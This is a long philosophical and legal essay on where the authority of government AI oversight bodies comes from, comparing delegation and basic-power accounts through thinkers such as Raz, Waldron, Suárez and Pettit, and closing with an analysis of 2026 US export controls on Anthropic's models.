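Wilkinson (2025), in *Anscombe's Philosophy of Law*, explains how a government could lose this kind of authority. A single unjust law still binds because it draws its force from the legal system as a whole. But a legal system that generally fails to protect people loses its justification and becomes banditry. Conversely, a crime syndicate can gain authority if it starts to run courts that protect people. By the same reasoning, an AI oversight body would keep its authority after one foolish order but lose it after a long record of approving dangerous models. Nobody would need to revoke that authority, but someone would still have to notice the loss.

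The columnist who quotes these passages for the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that people without a state could set up private courts with fair procedures. This is a good objection to Anscombe's argument as it stands, because she shows that punishment needs courts but not that all the courts must belong to one state.

### An inspector who knows more, and one who knows less

Another version of the basic-power account starts with the person who has to obey. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He calls his answer the service conception, and its central test comes from his book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). One person has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying than by deciding for herself. Raz adds that getting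 the right answer must matter more than choosing for oneself, so a skilled matchmaker could not order people to marry.

The reasons need not be ones the person cares about. A developer has a reason not to help a stranger make nerve gas, even if its managers care only about sales.

Suppose a developer trains a hundred models and has to decide whether each is safe to release. On its own, it would decide correctly 80 times. A government inspector who has read classified research on weapons and incident reports from other companies would decide correctly 90 times. If the developer always obeys her, it gets 90 right. If it obeys only when it agrees with her, it is relying on its own judgement and gets 80. Raz therefore thinks that an authority's order should replace the subject's own calculation rather than be one more consideration to weigh.

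The developer would do even better if it could spot the ten cases she gets wrong. Raz left room for an exception when a mistake is clear, which he distinguished from a large one. If only one number in a long sum has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see the error, however small. A total that is wrong by thousands can look fine until someone adds up the column again. An order that names the wrong model is a clear mistake, unlike a disputed reading of a test score, because the developer can point it out without reopening the question of safety.

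A different inspector who would decide correctly only 70 times would have no authority over this developer on expertise alone, although she might have it over a smaller firm that would get 60 right. Raz accepted that authority could vary in this way. He thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. A frontier developer resembles the pharmacologist because its staff built the model, and a small government testing centre may often judge the model less accurately than the developer does.

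She might still pass Raz's test if her mistakes do less harm than the developer's. Perhaps almost all of the developer's 20 mistakes are dangerous releases, because it makes money by releasing models, while most of her 30 are delays to harmless models. If one dangerous release could kill thousands of people, the developer would follow the reasons that apply to it better by obeying her, even though she makes more mistakes.

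The inspector may also be able to solve a problem that no company can solve alone. Three developers might each have good reason to spend two more months on testing but fear that the other two will launch first. She can give all three the same launch date without understanding their models, though this helps only if they all obey.

Raz's test doesn't settle who should apply it. Most developers will think they know better than the inspector, and some will be right. The law makes no exception for well-informed companies, and Raz concluded that legal systems generally claim more authority than they have. Knowing more also doesn't seem enough to justify force. A retired engineer may understand his neighbour's boiler better than she does, but he can't walk into her house and turn it off. He has a much better case if the boiler is about to explode and destroy the street. So the inspector's right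 to use force seems to depend on the danger to other people, which is where Kant and Anscombe began.

### Which body may act?

A. John Simmons, the defender of consent, invented an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers to show what is wrong with authority that needs no grant. In his example, some people in Montana set up the institute to find jobs for philosophers and pay them unemployment benefits, with the costs shared fairly. It then expands eastward and sends Simmons a bill. He thinks he owes the institute nothing, however just it is, because people cannot force an institution on him and then tell him he is morally bound to support it.

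The same problem would arise if a private laboratory with better staff than any government office announced that it would inspect frontier models and ordered developers to hand them over. It would have an important task and plenty of knowledge, so Anscombe's and Raz's arguments might seem to give it authority.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron tries to avoid this result. He takes from John Rawls the idea that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions, whether or not they have promised to. For Waldron, people owe that duty to an organisation only if it is just, it is capable of doing the job, and there is a good reason to recognise it rather than a rival. He calls the last condition "legitimacy", which here means something narrower than the right to exercise power.

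Waldron insists on one organisation because two sets of fair rules can still conflict. Making everyone drive on the left is as fair as making everyone drive on the right, but cars would collide in a town with both rules. Two inspectors could likewise demand safety tests that are each reasonable but impossible for a developer to satisfy together. Waldron also objects to the proposal for private courts because, if several organisations may enforce their own verdicts in one place, the old quarrels will return between better-organised opponents.

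In most countries it is easy to tell which organisation to recognise, because one state already dominates. If there are serious rivals, popular support can decide between them. Consent matters here, though not as a promise. Waldron compares it to a nomination. A majority can nominate the body to do the work, and the nomination also counts for people who voted against it and for foreigners who had no vote, because they already had a duty to support a just institution and the vote settles which one.

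Waldron thinks Simmons's institute fails because justice does not demand that philosophers get this help. He then imagines an institute for the homeless. If homeless people are entitled to more than the state gives them, and no other organisation offers to provide it, he thinks everyone might be morally bound to pay what the institute asks. He admits that this is uncomfortable. By the same reasoning, the private laboratory might have a claim on developers in a country with no public inspector, and would lose it when a competent public body took over the work. This concedes a lot to the laboratory, because it is a group of volunteers who can order a company to stop selling its product.

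#### Insiders and outsiders

Waldron's theory also has to explain what people owe to institutions in other countries. In 1985 French agents blew up a Greenpeace ship, the *Rainbow Warrior*, in Auckland harbour and killed a man. French officials were unhelpful to the New Zealand police, and many people believed the officials had urged the agents to lie in court. The officials had never agreed to New Zealand's laws and had gained little or nothing from them, but it still seems wrong that they obstructed its courts. Waldron concludes that everyone has a duty not to undermine just institutions anywhere. Insiders, the people whose claims an institution exists to settle, must also accept its decisions.

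A foreign customer of an American AI company would usually be an outsider to American oversight. She should not sabotage an inspector's work, but she doesn't have to obey him. A foreign developer whose model endangers Americans is a harder case. Waldron follows Kant in saying that people should first set up common institutions with their near neighbours, because they clash with them most, and extend those institutions as their dealings spread. Since a model can reach every country on the day of its release, the proper area for a common institution may be larger than any existing state.

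The course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* suggest that Simmons could call Waldron's argument circular, because states made the rules that cover only their own citizens and then claim authority on the ground that somebody has to administer those rules. Waldron can answer that neighbours would quarrel over land and water even if nobody had drawn a border. This explains why they need a common institution, but not why the border should run where it does. *Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* argues that his distinction between insiders and outsiders fails unless he adds a theory of fairness, on which people owe something in return for the benefits they receive.

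Even if he is right about states, the theory leaves open which office inside a state should inspect AI models. Anscombe's example of parents has the same gap. Children's needs explain why parents in general have authority, but a particular mother has authority over a particular child because the child is hers. Legislation usually has to provide the corresponding reason why a particular office has authority to inspect.

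### The police power

American law has a close counterpart to the basic power, called the police power, which is a state's general power to protect health, safety and welfare. The federal government has only the powers that the US Constitution gives it, but the states had the police power before they joined the union and kept it. A state therefore does not need a clause in the federal Constitution to allow it to ban a dangerous product.

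A Massachusetts statute required each town's board of health to order vaccination if the board thought it necessary for public health or safety. The vaccine was free, and an adult who refused had to pay $5. During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the board in Cambridge ordered vaccination for every inhabitant who had not been successfully vaccinated since 1 March 1897. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, and the authorities prosecuted him. He argued that the order violated his liberty under the Fourteenth Amendment.

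Jacobson lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), with two justices dissenting. Justice John Marshall Harlan concluded, in Morgan's (1986) summary, that nobody has an absolute right to control his own body. Harlan compared the community's right to protect itself from an epidemic to self-defence, which is basic-power reasoning, but he also cited the idea of a social compact from the Massachusetts constitution. The board of health could act only because the legislature had named it and told it when to order vaccination, so a group of worried doctors could not have issued the same order.

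Harlan wrote, in a passage reproduced in the Curry TB Center's *Jacobson vs Massachusetts* (2023), that courts may step in when officials use the police power in a way that is "arbitrary and oppressive in particular cases". Courts should also presume that a legislature intended exceptions where applying its words literally would have that result. Harlan had in mind someone whose health would make vaccination cruel.

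### A promise never to regulate

In 1867 the Mississippi legislature granted a 25-year charter to the Mississippi Agricultural, Educational, and Manufacturing Aid Society, a lottery company. In return the company paid $5,000 for the state university and agreed to pay $1,000 a year plus half of one per cent of its ticket receipts. The next year a convention wrote a new state constitution that banned lotteries, including those with charters, and the people ratified it in 1869. The attorney general took the lottery's operators to court in 1874. They replied that they had kept every term of the charter, which the state admitted, and that the US Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the obligation of contracts".

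The operators lost anyway because, as Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), "no legislature can bargain away the public health or the public morals". Government exists partly to protect both, and it has to deal with them as circumstances change. The charter was therefore only a licence, which the state could withdraw when the public good required it, whether or not the company had paid. Hobbes had reached a similar conclusion two centuries earlier about any sovereign that tried to give away its essential powers.

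Suppose a state tries to attract a frontier developer's data centre by passing a law that promises to apply no new safety rules to the company's models for 25 years. The company spends billions on the site. Five years later, one of its models helps somebody poison a reservoir, and the legislature wants to require testing before release. Under *Stone* it can, even if the company was not at fault and relied on the promise, because the earlier legislature had no power to bind later ones on a matter of public safety.

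Other parts of the deal might survive. Waite noted that the Court had upheld contracts exempting companies from tax, reasoning that taxation pays for government but is not part of governing. Still, he said a government that bargained away its whole power to tax would have abdicated. According to Justia's summary of an 1886 railroad case, a state could give up its power to limit fares, but only in explicit words. The distinctions are not very tidy. vLex's *Inalienable Police Power* points out that a state cannot contract away its power to take private land for public use, although that power hardly looks different in kind from taxation. A developer could probably rely on a clear tax exemption, but much less on a promise that nobody would ever inspect its models.

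The developer might also ask for money in place of immunity. In the 1980s, federal regulators made promises about accounting rules to investors who took over failing savings banks, and Congress later changed those rules. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress had been free to change the law, but that the government owed damages for breaking its agreements. A state that promised to compensate a developer for any future safety rule could still pass the rule, but the expense might deter it.

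*Stone* doesn't require a legislature to regulate anything. A state can leave AI developers unregulated for 25 years, provided that each new legislature is free to change course. The philosophers think that a government has a duty to protect people from grave harm, but the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution generally does not oblige a state to protect people from private violence.

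Waite also called the power of governing "a trust committed by the people to the government", as Locke could have done. On this reasoning, the legislature could not sell its successors' discretion because that discretion belonged to the people. The opinion therefore supports both accounts. Waite's remark that "the people themselves cannot do it" seems to favour the basic-power account, because someone who lends a power should be able to give it away. But he may only have meant that voters in one decade cannot bind voters in the next. Sieyès, who thought a nation could not bind itself by contract, would have agreed with that.

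### Does necessity justify too much?

Rulers have long found it easy to call what they want necessary. Hobbes used the same argument from necessity to support both courts and censorship. He reasoned that people act on their opinions, so whoever has to keep the peace must control which opinions reach the public.

American judges have made the same kind of mistake. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that let the state sterilise people in its institutions if officials judged them "feeble-minded". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes cited *Jacobson*, which had upheld a $5 penalty for refusing a vaccine, as precedent for an irreversible operation on a woman who threatened nobody. He wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes.

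In a passage that Nieswandt quotes, Anscombe calls necessity one of the "most commonly abused" forms of justification, and says that the supposed need for the goal is usually the suspicious part. She still thought the form of argument was sound, so a defender can say that Holmes misused it, since Virginia did not need to sterilise Carrie Buck to protect anyone. If the power exists to protect people from grave harm, an official who claims it must show that there is such a harm and that her order would help prevent it, and explain why a milder order would not do. On this account, a government that can deal with a dangerous model by restricting one of its functions has no right to take over the company.

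This reply answers the objection only if somebody other than the official can check what she says. Hobbes let the sovereign judge its own needs. Harlan gave that job partly to the courts, which did it badly in 1927. Kant said that nobody should be the sole judge in a dispute with a neighbour, and it is hard to see why a government in a dispute with a company should be exempt. Kant denied that subjects may resist their ruler, but his reason for having public judges is also a good reason to have judges who can overrule an inspector. Such judges would be less useful if the evidence were secret or they lacked the technical knowledge to assess it.

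### Political equality

Even a competent inspector who never exaggerates may seem to have too much power over people who are supposed to be her equals. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano develops this thought in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). People disagree about what justice requires and tend to favour solutions that suit their own interests and experience. If one group settles these disagreements by its own judgement, the others have reason to think their interests count for less. Giving everyone an equal say treats them as equals in a way they can all see. An expert who overrides a democratic decision because she thinks she knows better therefore wrongs her fellow citizens, even if she is right.

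In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny focuses more on what it means to be under someone else's power. A slave with a kind and sensible master is still a slave. In Kolodny's view, people who live under a government avoid being inferior to those who run it partly by having an equal opportunity to influence what it does, and good decisions cannot make up for the lack of that opportunity.

Raz's theory tests authority by how well people act when they obey. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that it cannot explain why democratic decisions might give people moral reasons to comply apart from the good results they bring. An inspector might know exactly how much a new model would raise the risk of a biological attack, and how many months earlier it would deliver a treatment for cancer, but those facts would not settle how much extra risk to accept for the earlier treatment.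 Voters could reasonably disagree with her about that, and she would have no special claim to be right.

Waldron can accept much of this. He says justice covers the distribution of political power as well as money, and that most people think an institution is just only if those subject to it can settle their disagreements by some form of voting. An undemocratic oversight body might therefore fail his first test. This is a good reply, but it brings him closer to the delegation account because it makes the public's equal say one of the conditions for the body's authority. The duty to have some such body still does not depend on a vote.

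Christiano also leaves room for experts. In his earlier book *The Rule of the Many* (1996), citizens choose society's aims and leave officials and specialists to work out the means. An inspector who measures a model against a limit set by an elected legislature is not putting herself above anyone. The division works less well when a law tells her only to prevent "unreasonable" risk, because she has to choose part of the aim herself.

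Acting without a grant of authority is easier to defend in an emergency. Someone who pulls a stranger out of the path of a bus does not become the stranger's superior, and it would be odd for the stranger to complain that he had no vote. A government that takes a dangerous model offline for a weekend can make a similar defence. An office that decides year after year which models people may use cannot make that defence, and the public should have an equal say in its purpose and who runs it.

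## Where the two accounts give different answers

Where a power came from and whether anyone can take it back are separate questions. The delegation account therefore does not imply that every power is revocable, and the basic-power account does not imply that every power is permanent, although they may sound as if they do.

### Lent, given away or never granted

Hobbes thought the people gave the sovereign its power and could not take it back. Each subject has promised all the others to accept the sovereign, so a majority that deposes it breaks its promise to anyone who still wants it, and also takes something that now belongs to the sovereign. But in *Leviathan* the sovereign also appoints every official, so a Hobbesian government could close its AI testing centre without explanation.

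The Spanish theologian Francisco Suárez (1548–1617) combined parts of both accounts. He thought people need to live in political communities, which cannot work without someone in charge. *Limited from the Outside* (Barroso, 2024) explains that he concluded political power belongs by nature to the community, not to its individual members, and that the community then transfers it to a ruler. Thomas Pink's introduction to Suárez's *Selections from Three Works* (2015) describes the transfer as an alienation, which makes it more like a sale than a loan. The community cannot recover the power unless the ruler breaks the conditions of the transfer, for instance by making war on his own people.

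Suárez, in *A Defence of the Catholic and Apostolic Faith* (1613), says that the community may then depose the ruler if it acts as a whole, after public deliberation. He holds that the original agreement never covered measures the community needs to survive. His predecessor Francisco de Vitoria had also held that political power rests on natural necessity and that rulers receive it from the community. *Francisco De Vitoria on the Nature and Source of Civil Authority* (2022) defends him against some readers' charge that these claims contradict each other. They seem compatible, since the first explains why the power exists and the second how a particular person came to hold it.

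A public body can also be easy to abolish even if nobody assigned the duty it carries out. A town's duty to protect people from fire doesn't come from a vote, but the council can close the fire brigade and pay the county to cover the area.

The accounts give these answers about an official's post, a body's mandate and the state's power itself:

| What someone wants to take back | Delegation account | Basic-power account |
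|---|---|---|
| An official's post | Yes. An agent can lose her post without a reason; a trustee can lose hers only for a breach or when her term ends. | Yes, if somebody else can do the work. |
| A body's mandate | Yes. Whoever gave the mandate can end it and need not replace the body. | Yes, if another body can take over or the danger has passed. |
| The state's power itself | Yes. The people can remove it through their constituent power. | No. The people can repeal the laws, but the duty to protect remains. |

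### The voters abolish oversight

In the imaginary country with the Model Testing Act, inspectors find that several AI models give real help to people who want to make a deadly virus. The country nevertheless votes 55 per cent to 45 for a constitutional amendment that forbids the state to test or restrict any model.

Under the delegation account, an inspector who visits a developer the following Monday has no more authority than a private citizen, but the state still has a duty to protect people from the virus under the basic-power account.

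This makes less difference to the inspector than one might expect. Waldron's version of the basic-power account requires a good reason to recognise one body rather than another, and these voters have just rejected every candidate. Suárez gave a similar answer about killing a usurper. He thought a private person could sometimes do this to free the country, because one may presume that a community wants to be free. But if the community expressly objects, "the state must be believed on this point", and the person has to stop.

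The accounts differ more sharply on what the legislature may do. Suppose a small outbreak occurs two years later. On the delegation account, legislators have to wait until the people amend the constitution again. On the basic-power account, they could act at once and treat the ban as void, much as the Supreme Court treated Mississippi's promise to the lottery company. The basic-power answer is hard to accept as a general rule, because a constitutional ban means little if legislators can ignore it whenever they think the danger is grave.

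The delegation account leaves out the people who voted against the amendment and the children who could not vote. People may accept a serious risk for themselves, but they may not impose it on others, and the majority gave up these people's protection as well as its own. The most credible answer is therefore that the voters could decide who may act for the state, but that they seriously wronged other people by leaving nobody to act for it. This charge would be weaker if the voters had reasonably judged that the same models would save more lives through medical research than they endangered.

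### One body replaces another

Both accounts allow a legislature to close its testing office on 31 March and open a new agency the next day with the same powers and most of the same staff. If the old director keeps sending letters to developers in April, the developers can ignore them, even if she knows more about models than anyone at the new agency. The statute explains why, because it settles which body has the job. The need for testing cannot explain it, since the old director could still meet that need.

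Suppose instead that the new agency opens in October with a third of the staff and nobody who understands viruses. The delegation account gives no special reason to object, because the legislature could have closed the office without replacing it. The basic-power account explains why the legislators have done something wrong, as a town would if it sold its fire engine six months before the new one arrived.

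Developers could also use the basic-power account to excuse disobedience. Anscombe ties authority to carrying out a necessary task, so a company could argue that it need not obey an agency that does the task badly. If every company could decide this for itself, the agency would have authority only over companies that thought it did the task well. It seems better to say that the agency's orders bind because a statute empowers it, and that anyone who thinks it incompetent should complain to the legislature.

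### An inspector goes beyond her mandate

An inspector reading test results one Saturday night realises that a model has got into the controls of a chemical plant and is about to release a toxic gas. Nobody at the developer answers the phone. Her minister is on a flight, and the duty judge cannot hear the case until morning. The Act lets her demand only test results, but she rings the data centre and orders the night manager to cut the power.

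On a strict delegation account, her order is void. Locke allowed for emergencies through what he called prerogative, a power to act for the public good without the law's direction and sometimes against it. His example was pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. He thought the people tacitly allowed the use of this power. But he gave it to the executive, and assuming that the public has also given it to every junior inspector would be risky.

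On the basic-power account, the inspector may act because she can prevent a grave harm, and a cleaner who saw the results on the inspector's screen could act for the same reason. The manager should cut the power because people near the plant are about to die, whoever rings him with the evidence. The inspector's job makes her easier to believe, but it doesn't give her a right to his obedience. This seems right. A manager who refused would be to blame for ignoring the danger, not for disobeying an official.

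Suárez's conditions for killing a usurper would also limit this kind of permission. The person who acts must have no superior to turn to and no milder method. The wrong must be obvious, and the remedy must not cause equal or greater harm. If there is doubt, the party in possession has the stronger position, and here that would be the developer. Suárez also allowed private people to defend others but not to punish. On these terms, the inspector could try to keep the power off until the judge was available on Sunday, but she could not fine the company or keep the model offline for a month because she distrusted its managers.

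### People abroad who granted nothing

A developer's model can help someone spread a disease that would kill people mainly in a neighbouring country. An office in the developer's government could stop the model, and the neighbours ask it to.

On the simplest delegation account, people in other countries have no claim on the office, because only its own public lent it its powers. Their own government may ban the model at home, but that would not stop someone elsewhere from using it to start an outbreak. It isn't credible that an office that could save ten million people has no duty to help them just because they live in another country.

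A defender of delegation can partly answer this problem with Locke's rule that people cannot give away more power than they have. Since nobody has a right to endanger strangers, voters cannot authorise their government to license a company to do it. This explains why the office must not approve the model, but not why it should spend money and effort finding out whether the model is dangerous to foreigners.

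The basic-power account gives the office a duty to foreigners more directly, because they need protection from disease as much as anyone else. Suárez thought everyone has a right to defend any innocent person, including someone in another country. He also thought duties between communities limit what a ruler may do at home. For example, a ruler may not close the borders to trade without a reasonable motive. But communities are equals, and no single power governs them all. On this view, the developer's government owes the neighbours some care, but the neighbours' officials cannot give its companies orders.

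If that government refuses to act, the neighbours may defend themselves. The basic-power account becomes dangerous here, because nearly 200 governments could each claim a right to disable any model they feared. A treaty could avoid this by naming one body to inspect models for all of them. The basic-power account gives the better answer about whom governments should protect, but governments would still need to agree on which body may give the orders.

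### Approval won with a lie

Ministers tell voters that an AI model caused a national blackout. In a referendum, 60 per cent vote to create a board that licenses models. A year later, a journalist shows that a fallen tree caused the blackout and that the ministers knew it.

On the delegation account, the government obtained the public's consent by fraud. If that made the consent void, every decision the board had made would be invalid, including any refusal to license a dangerous model. Under contract law, an agreement induced by fraud is usually valid until the deceived party cancels it. Under a similar rule, the board's orders would bind developers until the voters or the legislature cancelled its mandate, but the ministers who lied would deserve to lose their posts at once. This is more workable than treating the consent as void, because most campaigns include some false claims and nobody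 can prove which of them changed the result.

On the basic-power account, the board's authority depends mostly on whether the danger is real. If other evidence shows that AI models can bring down a power grid, the board may keep its authority despite the lie. If the models pose no grave danger, the board never had a good claim to authority, and would not have had one even if the campaign had been honest.

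This treats the lie too lightly. The deceived voters never had a fair chance to decide whether the board's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, yet a minister could reason that a false story does no harm as long as some other danger is real. The voters should get another vote, and if the danger is real, the board should keep working until then. Developers could corrupt a vote to abolish oversight in the same way, by giving false assurances.

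### A sovereign that sleeps

Some theorists have tried to combine the strengths of the two accounts. Richard Tuck's *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2016) builds on a sixteenth-century distinction between sovereignty and government. The sovereign decides the state's fundamental rules and who governs, and the government does the daily work. The title comes from Hobbes's *De Cive* (1642), which compares a democratic people to a monarch who appoints a vizier and goes to sleep. The people can choose who rules and roughly how, and then leave the governing to them.

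Hamel (2017), in *L'assemblée ou le plébiscite ?*, goes through Hobbes's examples of a people electing a king. If the people elects him for life but arranges to meet again when he dies, it remains sovereign and he only has the use of its power. If it elects him for a fixed term, he is merely its chief magistrate. Hobbes thought that a people gave its sovereignty away if it arranged no further meeting.

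For Tuck, a modern people acts as sovereign mainly by voting on constitutional questions. A government can use the powers it needs without tracing each one to a popular vote, while the people can still change the whole arrangement. On this view, the amendment that abolished AI oversight would be a sovereign decision, which the legislature had to obey. The view is much less useful when a legislature merely closes a testing office.

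Hamel objects that a sleeping king is one person who can wake at any moment, whereas a people exists only when it assembles, and someone else, often the government, has to assemble it. Martin Loughlin made a related complaint in the London Review of Books shortly before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. He argued that the government had called the vote to manage divisions in its own party, so the result was unlikely to be a decisive expression of the people's will.

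Hamel also objects that people who have been asleep wake up badly informed, and that officials are more likely to abuse their power if nobody is watching. This seems especially serious for AI, because voters who had ignored the subject for ten years would have to rely on what officials and developers told them, as the voters did in the blackout case. In *A Puzzle for Hobbes's Conception of Political Unity*, Field (2020) rejects the distinction more generally, both as a reading of Hobbes and as a concept.

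### Government as a trust

The legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent start from private relationships such as trusteeship and guardianship. In *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (2016), they place themselves in a long tradition that includes the Chief Justice's remark, in the Mississippi lottery case, that governing is a trust.

The fiduciary account doesn't depend on consent, since a guardian owes loyalty to a child who never appointed him. According to *Fiduciary Government*, by Criddle, Fox-Decent and colleagues, many scholars turned to fiduciary duty as they recognised the weaknesses of social contract theories. If these scholars are right, an inspector must be loyal, careful and fair to the people under her power, however she came to have it. The account also handles the blackout well, because it implies that the ministers betrayed the public by lying, whether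 or not AI models are dangerous, without implying that every order the board made is void.

Criddle (2010) argues in *Fiduciary Administration* that American agencies represent the public by acting reasonably and with deliberation for its welfare, and need not follow its passing wishes. Congress might therefore make agencies more representative by giving unelected administrators, instead of the President, the final say over agency rules. On this view, preventing the President from overruling an AI regulator would not make the regulator less democratic.

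The trust account has trouble with conflicts within the public. An inspector who shuts down an AI model may ruin its developer and inconvenience millions of customers, all of whom she serves. A private trustee could not usually ruin one beneficiary to protect the others. The trust account also fits poorly when a public body loses its authority without having done anything wrong, because voters expect to be able to close an honest and competent office when they want their money spent on something else.

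### Control by contestation

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a person is unfree if she lives at the mercy of someone else's will, however kindly they treat her. People need a coercive state to protect them from one another, but this seems to put them at the mercy of the state. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that they can avoid this if they share equally in controlling those in power.

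Voting is only part of this control. People must also be able to use courts, formal complaints and public protest to contest what officials do between elections. These channels should be open to every citizen, should not depend on the government's goodwill, and should have a real effect on what it does. Someone who loses can then regard the result as bad luck rather than a sign that another person controls her.

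In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit prefers this to theories that base a state's legitimacy on its benefits or merits, because a state could do well on either measure and still have people at its mercy. He adds in a note that a state's continued existence is not a voluntary choice, since there is no acceptable alternative, so the state doesn't dominate its members simply by continuing to exist.

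Pettit's view resembles the basic-power account when applied to the state as a whole, and the delegation account when applied to particular officials and bodies. A country can do without a given AI inspectorate, so the public should control whether to keep it. Pettit's view fits most of the five cases better than Tuck's view or the fiduciary theory. Without the whole people having to assemble, citizens could challenge the legislature for leaving a six-month gap in testing, expose the lie about the blackout, or make the inspector explain what she did on Saturday night.

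Contesting a decision does not take back the power to make it. Someone who challenges an order and loses still has to obey it, and the judge who decides the case also holds power. People also have unequal means to use these channels. A frontier developer can pay lawyers to fight every order, while a family living next to the chemical plant may not know that a model put them at risk.

Pettit's theory also leaves out the neighbours who are at risk from a foreign model. He treats legitimacy as a matter between a state and its "adult, able-minded, more or less permanently resident members". The neighbours are not members of the developer's state, so they have no share in controlling the office that could protect them.

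## The legal source of the powers now in use

The inspector in the imaginary country could trace her authority through a regulation and an Act to a constitution. American officials who want to stop a real AI model have a messier mix of sources: an executive order that compels nobody, an export law that Congress wrote with goods and technical secrets in mind, and promises companies made at the White House.

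### An invitation from the President

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. In the Federal Register text, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), he relies on his authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and cites no particular statute as its source. He had little need for one, because a president may tell his own departments what to work on, and anyone may invite a company to share its product.

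The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can hack. A developer may lend a model to the government, ask whether it qualifies, and help choose the trusted partners that will get it early.

Developers can decline to take part. Trump or a later president can revoke the order with a signature, as Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Congress can refuse to fund the scheme. Courts have little to review, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Voters are in the weakest position, because they cannot sensibly object to terms they have never seen. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

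Under a clause in Trump's order that people have often quoted since June, nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. This only stops officials from citing that section as their authority to require a licence, which is weaker than a ban on licensing. Another clause preserves the powers that other laws give to the departments. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law ten days later without breaching the order, although anyone who had taken the licensing clause as a promise had reason to feel misled.

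### The export letter

The authority for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June traces back to the US Constitution, which lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign nations. Congress used that power to pass the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department decides which exports need a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the regulations and may send a company an "is informed" letter, privately notifying it of a new licence requirement. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment that usually comes before a new rule. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the 12 June letter unprecedented because it covered every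 foreign national anywhere.

Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That regulation doesn't clearly support a ban that also covers a nurse in Canada, and he named no military-intelligence use for the models. If the ban rested on this regulation alone, a court might uphold it only for military-intelligence users in the listed countries, much as the inspector could demand test results but not a customer list.

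Lutnick also cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This is the government's better argument, because Congress mentions in that section informing a company that it needs a licence. But the section also requires several departments to identify the technologies together, with a period for public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). He may be right about the letter, but it would still matter whether anyone had followed the Act's process to identify frontier models as a technology to control.

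#### Is a chat an export?

Copying Fable's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, onto a disk and mailing it to Paris is clearly an export. But when a customer in Paris types a question, they receive only an answer, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

The regulations also treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. In 2016 the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The rule on releases to foreigners does not cover object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, although an engineer can sometimes, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

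The government has two replies. The first is that access to a model may eventually give away some of what its weights contain, because a foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to the model and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this practice, called distillation. The second is that the answers themselves are controlled technology if they contain information someone would need to build, say, a tool for a cyberattack. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein discussed this theory three days after the letter. But as the *Review*'s essay points out, the letter was about the models and did not single out any dangerous answers.

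In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible on its face but noted that export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. That is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access. Representatives would have had less reason to vote for the bill if they thought the department already had this power.

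The department seems to have had a good case for controlling the weights, including access to them by Anthropic's foreign employees, but its case for cutting off ordinary foreign customers was much weaker.

#### Who could undo it

Lutnick could lift the controls, and he did so in stages. In late June he let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In the letter granting this access, he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirement (quoted in Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). He withdrew all the controls on 30 June. The President could have ordered him to do so sooner, and Congress could have amended the 2018 Act, though a president who supported the controls could have vetoed the amendment.

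Courts have fewer grounds for overturning these decisions, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to challenge an unreasonable federal decision. A company can still argue that the department went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion Legaltech, a company that was not the target of the letter, sued in Washington on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which another trade statute protects from some controls. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so he had already done most of what a court could have ordered him to do.

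Anthropic would have taken a serious legal risk by ignoring the letter and making its arguments in court afterwards. The Miami Herald reported that Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and a wilful breach of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison. A company facing such penalties will usually obey an order before challenging it, even if it thinks the order is void.

### Promises at the White House

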